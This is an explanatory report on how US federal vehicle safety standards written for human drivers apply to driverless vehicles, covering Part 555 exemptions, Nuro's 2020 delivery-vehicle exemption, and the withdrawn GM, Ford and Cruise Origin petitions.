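# Exempting driverless vehicles and robots from safety standards written for human operators

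## How vehicle safety standards assume a driver, and how the law allows exceptions

A safety standard is a rule a machine must meet before anyone may sell or use it. Governments wrote most of these rules when every car, truck and aircraft had a person at the controls, and many require parts that person needs, such as a brake pedal or a mirror. A machine that drives itself may not need those parts, but leaving them out breaks the rule even if the machine is safe. Regulators have met this problem with delivery vehicles, robotaxis, trucks, drones and walking robots. They have often responded by granting an exemption, which is permission to depart from a named rule, usually for a limited time and with conditions.

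Many such cases have involved road vehicles in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a numbered series of rules for new vehicles. For example, No. 135 covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles, and No. 111 covers rear visibility.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather, make up its operational design domain. When the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as standing at the curb. An operator may also employ people to give remote assistance, which means advising a stuck vehicle from elsewhere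 or confirming a choice for it, but not driving it.

The most important legal term is "manually operated driving controls". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) repeats the agency's 2022 definition of these as controls that an occupant uses to steer or to change speed continuously and in real time, placed where an occupant could use them. A car with an automated driving system and a steering wheel has such controls even if nobody ever touches the wheel.

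### Self-certification and the ban on noncompliant vehicles

In Europe and some other places, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it, a system called type approval. The United States uses self-certification instead. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle complies with the applicable standards and permanently attaches a label saying so. It may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, so a company that reads a standard in its own favor can put vehicles on the road first and argue with the agency later.

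The certificate matters because section 30112 of the same title forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell, import or introduce into interstate commerce a vehicle that lacks one or fails an applicable standard. The ban covers more than sales, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping its robotaxis and selling rides. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) accordingly treats leasing a noncompliant vehicle, or operating it commercially on public roads, the same as selling it.

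Most exceptions to the ban have little to do with automated driving, such as those for vehicles at least 25 years old and vehicles for export. A more relevant exception, in force since December 2015, lets a manufacturer put noncompliant vehicles on the road solely for testing or evaluation if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. Congress limited this exception to companies that had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States by that date, which included established carmakers such as Ford but excluded any start-up whose first product was a robotaxi.

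### Four rules written for a person in the driver's seat

Each of the following standards addresses a real hazard and requires a part designed for a human body. The hazard is easier to separate from the part in some standards than in others.

Stopping-distance limits are the clearest example of a safety requirement that does not depend on who or what applies the brakes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, a car traveling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 meters in at least one of six attempts, both fully and lightly loaded, without leaving a lane 3.5 meters wide. For vehicles too slow for that test, the limit is S = 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in km/h and S is the distance in meters, so a vehicle tested at 65 km/h must stop within about 32 meters.

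The same standard, however, requires a foot control for the service brakes and a warning light in front of the driver and in clear view. Testers measure stopping distance from the point at which they apply force to the brake control, and that force must be between 65 and 500 newtons. A car without a pedal therefore lacks a required part, and testers have no point from which to measure its stopping distance, even if it stops quickly.

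The driver is harder to separate from the rules on rear view, because they define the hazard in terms of the driver. The stated purpose of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility* is to reduce the deaths and injuries that occur when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear. The underlying hazard, that a vehicle backs over a child or moves across into a car alongside, can occur without a driver. But the standard's requirements are written for human eyes. The inside mirror must give a field of view at least 20 degrees wide, measured from the likely eye position of a man at the 95th percentile of size, and it must show the road from no more than 61 meters behind the car out to the horizon. New cars must also display a rearview image within two seconds of the start of reversing, and by definition that image goes to "the vehicle operator". Cameras that feed a computer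 can cover the same area without showing anyone a picture, but they do not satisfy that wording, however well the software detects children.

NHTSA wrote in its 2026 proposal that No. 104 (wiping and washing) and No. 103 (defrosting) both assume that someone must see through the windshield to drive safely. No. 104 defines the areas of glass that wipers must clear by angles from the presumed position of the driver's eyes. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the wipers of a wide passenger car must clear 80 percent of an area that reaches 18 degrees to the left of the eyes, 56 to the right, 10 up and 5 down, and 99 percent of a much smaller area in the middle. NHTSA's proposal would keep these requirements for vehicles with manual controls.

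Clean glass adds little to driving safety in a car whose software relies on cameras and laser sensors on the body, though passengers may want to look out before they open a door. Rain and mud can still block the sensors, and No. 104 does not set a percentage of sensor area that must be kept clear. NHTSA relies instead on its general power over defects, and warned in the proposal that failing to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions from them could be a safety defect.

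FMVSS No. 102 requires a shift-position display, which shows whether a car is in park, reverse or drive. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmission shift position sequence, starter interlock, and transmission braking effect* (2011), the standard is meant to reduce the likelihood of shifting errors, keep the driver from starting the engine in a drive position, and provide some extra braking below 40 km/h. The display serves the first purpose by helping a person who might misjudge which gear the car is in. Software that selects the gear does not use the display, so the display would not prevent it from selecting the wrong gear, though that error would still be dangerous. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) therefore proposes to drop the display requirement, rather than the whole standard, for vehicles without manual controls.

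### No standard tests the driving

All four rules require equipment for a driver, and none measures how well anyone drives. States assess human drivers through licensing, so the federal standards could omit driving skill. With an ADS, driving skill becomes a property of the vehicle, and no FMVSS covers it. NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026 that it had begun the process of writing performance requirements for these systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on July 31, reported no proposed text for those requirements.

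Part of the difficulty in writing a standard for automated driving is legal. A federal standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and state its requirements in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle will pass. A requirement to stop within 70 meters from 100 km/h easily meets these conditions, but nobody has yet written one for competent driving in city traffic that does. In June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving, which is not itself a federal motor vehicle safety standard and takes a different approach. The draft on which NHTSA sought comment would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, monitor vehicles after deployment and submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably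 safe for a stated use.

A company can fit an ADS to a conventional car, keep the wheel and pedals, and meet every federal standard without showing NHTSA anything about how the software drives. If it removes a pedal from the same car, it has a compliance problem, and the agency may then examine the whole vehicle, including the software, even though the missing pedal has little bearing on how well the car drives itself.

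NHTSA collects information about both cars after crashes happen. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance, which a person must still supervise. Between June 2025 and the end of that year, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes with an ADS and 787 with driver assistance. These counts don't account for miles driven, so they can't show which kind of system is safer. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies about reported crashes had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

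### The general exemption, step by step

The main lawful way around the ban is section 30113 of the U.S. Code, which allows the Secretary of Transportation to exempt vehicles from a standard temporarily. The Secretary has delegated this power to NHTSA. Part 555 of the federal regulations sets out the detailed procedure, so people in the field call these "Part 555 exemptions".

The process starts with the manufacturer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, the application must identify each standard, or portion of a standard, from which the company wants relief. It must state how long the exemption should last, and explain why granting it would serve the public interest. Knowingly false information exposes the applicant to criminal penalties. The application must also rest on at least one of four grounds:

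| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship, and the company has tried in good faith to comply | Open only to companies that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
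| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test such a vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equivalent overall safety | Compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |

Unlike the other grounds, the hardship ground limits the size of the company, and the statute adds no separate cap on the number of exempted vehicles. The company must submit an itemized cost for fixing each noncompliant part, three years of balance sheets, and a plan either to comply fully or to end production. This suits a small carmaker that needs more time to meet a rule, but not a company that never intends to install a pedal. According to NHTSA, applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on at least one of the other three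 grounds.

Of these grounds, equivalent overall safety fits a car without controls most directly. That ground compares whole vehicles rather than one feature with one standard, so a strength in one place can in principle offset a weakness in another. The applicant has to describe how the vehicle differs from a compliant one and what safety equipment it carries beyond the legal minimum. It must also supply the results of any tests in which the vehicle failed the standard, "expressed as comparative performance levels". This is possible for a car that stops in 75 meters when the limit is 70, but there is no such number for a car with no mirror, so the applicant has to rely on a later item in the same list, which allows "other arguments". The statute also does not specify which nonexempt vehicles to use for the comparison or whether the quality of the driving counts, so NHTSA has to decide.

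After receiving an application, NHTSA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and places the application in a public docket with any trade secrets blacked out. It may ask for comments at once or wait until the applicant has supplied missing information. This stage can take months. The robotaxi company Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, and NHTSA then asked it further questions about the vehicle, its automated driving system and its operations. The notice opening a 30-day comment period appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on March 11. The agency holds no formal hearing, but anyone may ask in writing for an informal meeting with its officials.

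To grant an exemption, NHTSA must find that one of the four grounds applies and also that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. It can therefore refuse an exemption for a vehicle that passes the safety comparison. Either way, the agency publishes a notice giving its reasons. A refused applicant may try again with new information or arguments. A successful applicant may normally start production on the day the notice appears, and must put a label on the windshield or a side window of every exempted vehicle listing the standards it does not meet.

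The two or three years limit when vehicles can be built, not how long they can be used. A vehicle built during that period may stay in service afterward, and the terms of the exemption apply to it for its whole life. On the grounds with an annual limit, a two-year exemption therefore covers at most 5,000 vehicles, a small number for companies the size of General Motors and Ford, both of which petitioned. A manufacturer can apply for renewal through the same process. If it files a proper application at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

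The statute lets the Secretary attach any terms to an exemption that the Secretary "considers appropriate". NHTSA long used this power sparingly, and when it did set terms, they were fixed for the life of the vehicles. In June 2025 the agency announced a different method for automated vehicles. The exemption now carries a permanent condition that the vehicles remain under NHTSA's oversight, and a separate document, the operational authorization, sets the current operating conditions. The agency can change that document without granting a new exemption, for example when the company wants to enter another city. NHTSA argues that an automated driving system changes constantly, so terms suited to a small, slow deployment soon stop fitting, and that reviewers can decide faster if they don't have to foresee every later version. The new method seems to reduce public scrutiny.

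The public has less opportunity to scrutinize later authorizations than the application. The law guarantees a comment period on the application, but NHTSA has promised only to place later authorizations in the docket.

NHTSA also ends or modifies an exemption if it no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the law, or if the manufacturer obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition NHTSA to do so.

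### The special exemption

Section 30114(a) creates a second kind of permission, the special exemption, sometimes called a demonstration exemption. It covers noncompliant vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing, show or display, on terms the Secretary decides are necessary for those purposes. The legal requirements are lighter than for the general exemption, which lets a company do business with a vehicle. The section contains no test of equivalent safety, no comment period and no annual limit, and NHTSA answers the applicant by letter. From 2016 through 2025 the agency issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, in over 360 projects across 31 states. Until April 2025 it considered only imports, because its regulations under this section dealt only with them, which put companies that built their vehicles in the United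 States at a disadvantage. It has since granted special exemptions to American-built vehicles too.

### Three ways to market

A company that wants to sell or commercially operate a vehicle without driver controls can claim that the vehicle complies with the standards, obtain a general exemption, or wait for NHTSA to change the standards.

Claiming compliance is the fastest route. The ban covers only "applicable" standards, so a manufacturer can argue that a requirement for driver's equipment does not apply to a vehicle without a driver, or that its design meets the wording in an unexpected way. It then certifies the vehicle and puts it into use, with no annual limit on the number of vehicles and no public comment. Zoox did this in 2022, and Tesla did it with its Cybercab. The argument is easier to make for a mirror than for a brake pedal, which Standard No. 135 explicitly requires. If NHTSA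 disagrees, the company may already have a fleet on the road that it cannot lawfully operate.

An exemption removes that uncertainty, at the price of the annual limit, the conditions and the months of review.

A company that waits for NHTSA to change a standard takes on no legal risk, but the agency decides when the change happens. NHTSA first asked for public comment in February 2018 on removing regulatory barriers to automated vehicles. In March 2026 it proposed lifting the wiper requirement for vehicles without manual controls, and the change would apply only to vehicles built at least 180 days after a final rule.

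## Nuro's delivery vehicle: the first exemption, 2020

Nuro, a robotics company in Mountain View, California, obtained the first general exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system. It applied in October 2018, and NHTSA granted the exemption on February 11, 2020. Its vehicle, the R2X, carries goods and has no room for people, so the agency did not have to consider passenger safety.

In *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2018), Nuro's president, Dave Ferguson, described a battery-powered vehicle with two cargo compartments and no seats or steering wheel. It weighed roughly 2,500 pounds empty and could not exceed 25 mph. Its software used 12 cameras, radar and a roof-mounted lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Trained operators could take over and drive it remotely, which goes further than remote assistance. Nuro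 planned to own the whole fleet and deliver for local shops.

### A standard written for golf carts

The R2X belongs to a legal class called low-speed vehicles, which have four wheels, a top speed above 20 but no more than 25 mph, and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. NHTSA created the class in 1998, when vehicles the size of golf carts were starting to use public roads. They mostly ran in planned communities and around golf courses, and the agency saw no need to apply all of its safety standards to them.

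A low-speed vehicle has to meet only Standard No. 500, which is mostly a list of equipment: lights, reflectors, a parking brake, mirrors, a windshield, seat belts, an identification number and a backup camera. The standard sets no stopping distance, includes no crash test, and does not require a steering wheel or a brake pedal. In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA pointed out that nothing in the standards stopped Nuro from building a low-speed vehicle with no occupants and no human controls.

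In December 2018, two months after petitioning, Nuro began delivering groceries for a Kroger supermarket in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1. The R1 was very similar to the vehicle in the petition, but it had mirrors and a compliant windshield, and Nuro had certified the vehicle itself. The petition therefore concerned whether Nuro could leave a few required features off its next vehicle, not whether a driverless delivery vehicle could use public roads.

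### Whom the three requirements protected

Nuro asked to be exempted from the mirror and windshield requirements and from part of the rear-visibility rule. Two useful questions about each are whom it protected and whether that person is still present.

Standard No. 500 requires a mirror on the driver's side and another either on the passenger's side or inside, so that the driver can see what is behind the vehicle. The R2X has no driver, and NHTSA accepted that its software gets the same information from sensors. Mirrors can also help passengers check for cyclists before they open a door, but the R2X carries no passengers. The agency thought an outside mirror was, if anything, a slight hazard to people around the vehicle, because it sticks out and can hit them.

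The windshield gives the driver a view of the road and keeps people inside from being cut or thrown out in a crash. Neither purpose applies to an R2X. Nuro also claimed that leaving out the safety glass, which is heavy and needs stiff pillars to hold it, allowed a soft front that would give way when it hit a pedestrian. Two commenters, the campaign group Advocates for Highway Safety and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state motor vehicle agencies, replied that Nuro had supplied too little information to judge this. NHTSA agreed and gave the soft front no weight. It did not need to rely on that claim, because removing a windshield that protects nobody does not reduce safety. A windshield also shows other road users which way a vehicle is facing, so Nuro fitted a plate that looks like one.

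The third requirement limits "linger time", how long the backup camera's picture may stay on after the vehicle stops reversing. The manufacturer can choose a cutoff of 10 mph, 10 meters or 10 seconds of forward travel. The limit exists because a lit screen can distract a driver, especially at night. NHTSA saw no such danger when software drives, and no reason a constant rear view would make the vehicle less safe. Nuro had also asked for relief from a neighboring clause on deactivating the picture, but the agency called that request moot because the clause only prevents the picture from turning off too early.

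The rear-visibility rule protects people behind the vehicle, who are at risk whether or not it has a driver. NHTSA kept the requirements on how much the camera must cover, how large objects must appear and how quickly the image must be available. It waived only the test steps that were impossible on an R2X, and accepted Nuro's substitutes. Testers would charge the battery instead of filling the fuel tank, open a cargo door instead of the driver's door, and judge the image from a remote operator's seat.

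Nuro needed these waivers because of a letter NHTSA sent in 2016 to Google, which was developing a self-driving car. The agency accepted that software could count as the "driver" under No. 111, but said a manufacturer could not certify such a vehicle until NHTSA had a way to verify compliance. In the Nuro decision, NHTSA conceded that the letter had departed, without explanation, from the agency's long-standing position that manufacturers can certify a vehicle without using its test procedures. It promised to clarify the point separately.

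Advocates for Highway Safety asked NHTSA to consider whether the R2X would brake for an object behind it, since a backup camera prevents a crash only if the driver brakes. The agency declined because, in its view, No. 111 makes sure that drivers get the information and does not regulate what they do with it. NHTSA also thought the significant research needed to write a requirement for braking by software was not feasible for an exemption covering a limited number of vehicles. If the R2X failed to brake properly, the agency could use its power over defects.

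Nuro had offered some evidence on braking. NHTSA had earlier estimated the share of fatal backing crashes a device would prevent by multiplying three figures: how often the victim was within the device's view, how often the device worked, and how often the driver reacted. For a camera with a 180-degree view, this gives 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.37, or about 33 percent. Ferguson put all three figures at 100 percent for the R2X. He based the figure for reactions on a simulation of 12 scenes, picked at random from two months of driving, in which the software detected the pedestrian or object and avoided a crash every time.

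Twelve scenes are far too few to support that figure. Software that failed one time in five would still pass all twelve about 7 percent of the time, and the sample was not limited to reversing. The simulation did not affect the outcome, though, because NHTSA treated driving quality as irrelevant to its safety finding.

### Comparing the R2X with a compliant copy

Nuro applied on the low-emission ground, which allows some loss of safety as long as the loss is not unreasonable. AAMVA and Advocates objected that mirrors and windshields have nothing to do with electric propulsion. NHTSA replied that the statute requires no link between the low emissions and the waived rules, and that the agency had granted similar petitions before.

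The agency also granted the petition on the stricter ground of equivalent overall safety. That ground applies only if compliance would prevent the company from "selling" the vehicle. Nuro did not plan to sell any, but the agency read the word broadly enough to cover a company that keeps its vehicles.

For both grounds, NHTSA based its safety finding on the same comparison, between the R2X and a hypothetical R2X that had mirrors, a compliant windshield and a rear image that turned off on time. Both versions would carry no people and use the same driving software. The agency concluded that the exempt version was at least as safe because the two differed only in features that had no safety benefit on such a vehicle.

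This comparison leaves out how well the software drives, which would be the same in both vehicles. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had argued that the standards are often implicitly biased toward a human operator. It said a company that wanted to drop the mirrors should therefore have to show that its software would respond to a potential crash as a person using mirrors would. NHTSA answered that its task under the law was to judge relative safety, not whether the vehicle met an absolute threshold. It left open whether it would examine the software if a company sought relief from many more standards than Nuro had.

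NHTSA's answer depends on its choice of comparison vehicle. If the agency had compared the R2X with an ordinary low-speed vehicle driven by a person, the main question would have been the R2X's driving. But refusing the exemption would not have kept the software off the road, because Nuro could have added mirrors and a windshield and deployed the same system, as it had with the R1. The agency also wrote that, given Nuro's record of road testing, it had no basis to believe that the software posed an unreasonable risk.

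### Terms for the life of the vehicles

Most of the conditions NHTSA attached to the exemption concern the software, which played no part in the safety finding. NHTSA interpreted its power to set terms as covering matters unrelated to the waived rules.

NHTSA said it wanted more oversight because this was its first general exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system, the technology was new, and the vehicles would operate commercially and often meet the public. It also needed Nuro to supply data, since it had found the exemption to be in the public interest partly because the data would help it write later rules. It based the terms on those it already used for imported automated vehicles in tests and demonstrations.

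| Occasion | What Nuro had to do |
|---|---|
| A crash in which the R2X was moving, or another motor vehicle struck it | Tell NHTSA within 24 hours. Within 7 more days, send data on speed, braking and the force of the impact, with a timeline of the last 30 seconds showing what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what commands it gave. Report any part a remote operator played. |
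| Every 90 days | Report miles driven by the software and by remote operators, with maps of where. Describe material changes to the software or its operational design domain, traffic violations, sudden hard braking or swerving, unexpected interactions with people or objects, attempts by police to deal with the vehicle, emergency pullovers and remote takeovers. |
| Every quarter | Make staff available to meet NHTSA. |
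| A cybersecurity incident that could affect safety | Stop every R2X immediately, tell NHTSA within 24 hours, and get its approval before restarting. |
| At all times | Be able to order the whole fleet to stop safely. Obey state and local law, keep ownership and control of every vehicle, and run a hotline or similar channel for safety concerns. |

These terms apply for the useful life of each vehicle. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, had wanted any reporting to stop after two years and to cover only the waived requirements. Nuro had also suggested narrower reports. NHTSA rejected both proposals because it said they would weaken its oversight and limit what it could learn. AAMVA and Advocates had argued for reporting throughout the vehicles' lives, because the vehicles could outlast the exemption and their software would change. If Nuro broke the terms, NHTSA could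 end the exemption.

NHTSA set few limits on where and how the R2X could operate. The terms do not specify any cities, hours or weather conditions. Nuro could extend the operational design domain without federal approval, as long as state and local law allowed it, and describe the change in its next 90-day report. Most states restrict where low-speed vehicles may go.

The term on community outreach is also weaker than NHTSA's explanation of it. AAMVA and the motoring organization AAA had asked for more engagement with the places where the R2X would run. NHTSA replied that the terms would make Nuro certify that it had engaged with state and local authorities and obtained any approval the law required. But the term only obliges Nuro to coordinate with them "as required by the laws or regulations of that jurisdiction", so it has no effect where local law doesn't require coordination.

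Three commenters thought Nuro had said too little about hacking. NHTSA saw no reason to think the R2X was at greater risk than a version that met the standards would be, but it added the cybersecurity terms anyway.

NHTSA was less willing to require equipment. The Center for Auto Safety asked for a release inside the cargo compartments, like the one that lets a person trapped in a car trunk get out. NHTSA encouraged Nuro to consider the idea, but said it had no legal basis to impose a standard that does not apply to low-speed vehicles, even as a condition of an exemption. In practical terms, this seems the weakest of its replies, because a vehicle without seats can still have someone inside it, such as a child who climbs into a grocery compartment.

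AAMVA also wanted Nuro to seek an exemption from the seat-belt requirement. It feared that not doing so would set a precedent for manufacturers to decide for themselves which rules applied to them. NHTSA replied that No. 500 requires a belt at each designated seating position, and the R2X has no such positions.

### What Nuro did with the exemption

The exemption allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 vehicles, the legal maximum, before it ended on February 10, 2022. Ferguson wrote that the initial pilot on public roads would involve few vehicles, but the number is redacted in the public copy of the petition. He expected larger-scale production to wait for a later model. The 5,000 limit does not show how many R2Xs Nuro built, and NHTSA's terms did not require a public count.

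Soon after the grant, a Nuro executive told Fortune (2020) that the company would take its next step once further rule changes let it operate at full speed. Nuro put off mass production of its next model in 2023, began licensing its driving system to carmakers and ride services in 2024, and did not become a large manufacturer of delivery vehicles.

### Robomart's application

In July 2026 another delivery company, Robomart, based in the Los Angeles area, was seeking relief from Standard No. 500. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that the agency was reviewing its application. According to Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), its electric RM5 has ten lockers and a top speed of 25 mph. It weighs 2,205 pounds empty and can carry 500, which keeps it within the weight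 limit for low-speed vehicles. It operates only in mapped areas with mobile coverage, and not on highways or in extreme weather. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in August that Robomart planned to launch in Austin, Texas, later that year.

The application covers several requirements of No. 500. NHTSA said in its notice of receipt that it would ask for public comment after an initial review, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. If Robomart wants to drop the mirrors and windshield, most of the 2020 reasoning should apply, since the RM5 also carries only goods. NHTSA would probably oversee the vehicle differently, because it now puts operating conditions in a separate document that it can revise.

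## General Motors' and Ford's petitions and the annual limit

General Motors (GM) petitioned in January 2018, nine months before Nuro, to exempt a passenger car with no steering wheel or pedals, which was a much harder request to grant than Nuro's. NHTSA opened both petitions for public comment on the same day in March 2019. It granted Nuro's eleven months later but never decided GM's. Ford petitioned in 2021 and GM tried again with a new vehicle in 2022, but both companies withdrew their petitions before NHTSA ruled.

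| | GM's modified Bolt | Ford's dual-mode vehicle | GM's Cruise Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition filed | January 2018 | July 28, 2021 | February 17, 2022 |
| Public comment opened | March 19, 2019 | July 21, 2022 | July 21, 2022 |
| Withdrawal | Announced October 2020 | February 13, 2023 | October 2024 |
| Time without a decision | About 33 months | About 18 months | About 32 months |
| Standards affected | Parts of 16 | Parts of 7 | Parts of 9, later 6 |
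| Grounds | New safety feature; low-emission vehicle | Equivalent overall safety | Equivalent overall safety; low-emission vehicle |

In all three petitions, the company asked for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and planned to keep the vehicles in a fleet rather than sell them to the public.

### A Bolt without a steering wheel

The first vehicle GM sought to exempt was a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric hatchback, without manual controls. Its software came from Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019) lists 16 standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, stability control, tire-pressure warnings and crash protection for the driver.

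GM disliked the word "exemption" and argued that it would meet the purpose of every rule by other means. Where a standard requires a warning light for the driver, the software would receive the same information electronically. GM would measure stopping distances on test versions of the car with a steering wheel and pedals, and use the results to certify braking performance. Because the driverless car would have no steering wheel, GM would position the crash-test dummy in the left front seat the same way as in the right front seat.

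The petition described these tests but did not include their results, and NHTSA presumed that GM had not yet run the tests. The omission mattered because an applicant on the new-safety-feature ground has to submit test results.

NHTSA also wrote that this was the first petition that would require it to compare a vehicle that makes its own driving decisions with one in which a person makes nearly all of them. It asked the public whether and how it should check that the software steers and brakes at least as well as an average driver. It also asked how to judge the car's left turns across oncoming traffic, and whether to consider what the car would do if a police officer's directions contradicted a traffic light.

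NHTSA later avoided these questions in its Nuro decision by comparing the vehicle with a compliant copy running the same software. That comparison would have helped GM too, since a Bolt with Cruise's software and a steering wheel was already legal. But a person riding in the compliant Bolt could in principle take the wheel. NHTSA would still have had to decide whether removing that option made the car safer, as GM argued, because passengers could no longer interfere with the driving.

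GM expected to start at low speeds, in daylight and fair weather, on streets with one lane each way, and to relax these limits later. NHTSA noted that the cars' record during the two-year exemption might therefore not predict their safety over the rest of their service lives. It raised the possibility of setting conditions that would loosen as evidence of the cars' safety built up, and of quickly approving a number of cars well below 2,500.

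### Ford's two driving modes

Ford's vehicle was a hybrid for ride services and deliveries, and it had unconventional driving controls. According to NHTSA's 2022 notice on the Ford petition, only trained operators could use them, and only after switching the vehicle to manual mode while it was stopped. In that mode it would meet every standard. When the software drove, the vehicle would turn off or withhold most of the controls and displays, so it would violate seven standards.

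Ford needed an exemption to disable equipment that the vehicle already had. It argued that working controls within reach of passengers were dangerous because someone might, for example, change the headlights and confuse both the software and other road users. Ford also said that applying the rear-visibility limit on linger time to its sensors would mean switching off the software's rear view whenever the vehicle was not reversing.

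If the software detected a minor fault, the car would finish the trip and go in for service. For a more serious fault, it would find a parking place or pull onto the shoulder. For the most serious, it would put on its hazard lights and stop in its path. San Francisco officials soon complained about Cruise's cars stopping in this way.

### The Cruise Origin

The Origin was a new design, roughly the size of a sport utility vehicle, with sliding doors and two rows of seats facing each other. GM's second petition covered fewer standards than its first. It listed nine, and a crash-protection rule that NHTSA issued in March 2022 then made relief from three of them unnecessary. The Origin also weighed 3,640 kg fully loaded, just over the 3,500 kg limit for the light-vehicle brake standard, No. 135, so GM did not need relief from that standard's foot-pedal requirement.

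NHTSA's *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2022) lists the six remaining standards, which covered the gear display, windshield wipers, light switches, mirrors and rearview image, sun visors, and a seat-belt warning. Some of the differences were small. For example, the Origin did warn passengers who had not buckled up, but its warning responded to a button that starts the ride, while the standard ties the warning to an ignition switch.

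GM now relied on the Nuro decision as a precedent for vehicles without mirrors or manual controls. It also pointed to more than three million miles of automated driving by Cruise without a serious injury or death. That record is some evidence about the risk of serious injury but very little about the risk of death, as the arithmetic below shows.

NHTSA proposed roughly the same reporting terms for GM as for Nuro, but said additional terms might be appropriate because the Origin would carry people and would not be limited to 25 mph. It also asked whether GM should report on wheelchair access, energy use, and how fairly it served neighborhoods of different incomes.

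San Francisco, where Cruise was already carrying passengers in driverless Bolts, asked NHTSA in August 2023 to require data on the new hazards of driverless operations as a condition of any exemption (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). The city said it knew of no state or federal agency collecting such data. It was concerned about what it called "street interference incidents", many of which involve no crash and so would not be reported under the Standing General Order, which covers crashes.

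### How much of the delay was NHTSA's

The Bolt petition is the clearest case of regulatory delay. NHTSA took 14 months to open it for comment and still had not decided 17 months after the comment period closed. GM's missing test results contributed to the delay. But GM had also moved on to a better vehicle, the Origin, by October 2020, when it and Cruise announced that they would drop the Bolt petition and file one for the Origin (Reuters, 2020).

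Ford's withdrawal had more to do with its own situation than with NHTSA's delay. NHTSA was slow, taking until July 2022 to ask for comments after meeting with Ford three times between August and October 2021. But Argo AI, the company developing the driving software, shut down in 2022, and Ford gave that as its reason in the withdrawal letter. Tech Newsday's *Ford withdraws petition to deploy self-driving vehicles* (2023) quotes the letter as saying that the road to profitable self-driving at scale "will be a long one" and that Ford preferred to work on technology that needed no exemption. Even if NHTSA had granted the petition quickly, Ford would have had no one to write the vehicle's software.

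Reuters' *US to decide on GM request to deploy self-driving cars* (2023) reported that on July 12, 2023, NHTSA's acting head, Ann Carlson, promised a decision on GM's petition for the Origin "in the coming weeks". NHTSA had not decided by October 2, when another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit for driverless operation. NHTSA had already held the petition for over 19 months when the crash happened, so the crash can explain only the later part of the delay.

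Cruise's conduct after the crash made things much worse. Chapman (2024) of the Associated Press reported a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully to NHTSA. In November 2024 Cruise admitted trying to sway federal investigators with a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into GM Cruise self-driving vehicles over pedestrian risks* (2025). An exemption depends on the company telling NHTSA what its vehicles do, so it is hard to see how the agency could have granted one in those months.

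GM shelved the Origin in July 2024. A spokesperson, quoted by the radio station WDEZ, said switching to a new Bolt was cheaper and avoided an "uncertain path to regulatory compliance" that could slow the Origin's growth. GM withdrew the petition in October and ended its robotaxi work in December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016.

Cruise ran a driverless service without the exemption by using Bolts that kept the steering wheel and pedals. The car that dragged the pedestrian was one of these Bolts and met the federal standards.

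### What counts toward the 2,500

The statute's annual limit applies to vehicles "sold" in the United States. Read literally, it would not apply to GM or Ford, since neither planned to sell its vehicles. But NHTSA's 2026 guidance describes the limit as covering vehicles that a company sells, leases or operates on public roads for commercial purposes, so a robotaxi that carries paying passengers counts. The same broad reading of "selling" helped Nuro qualify for its exemption.

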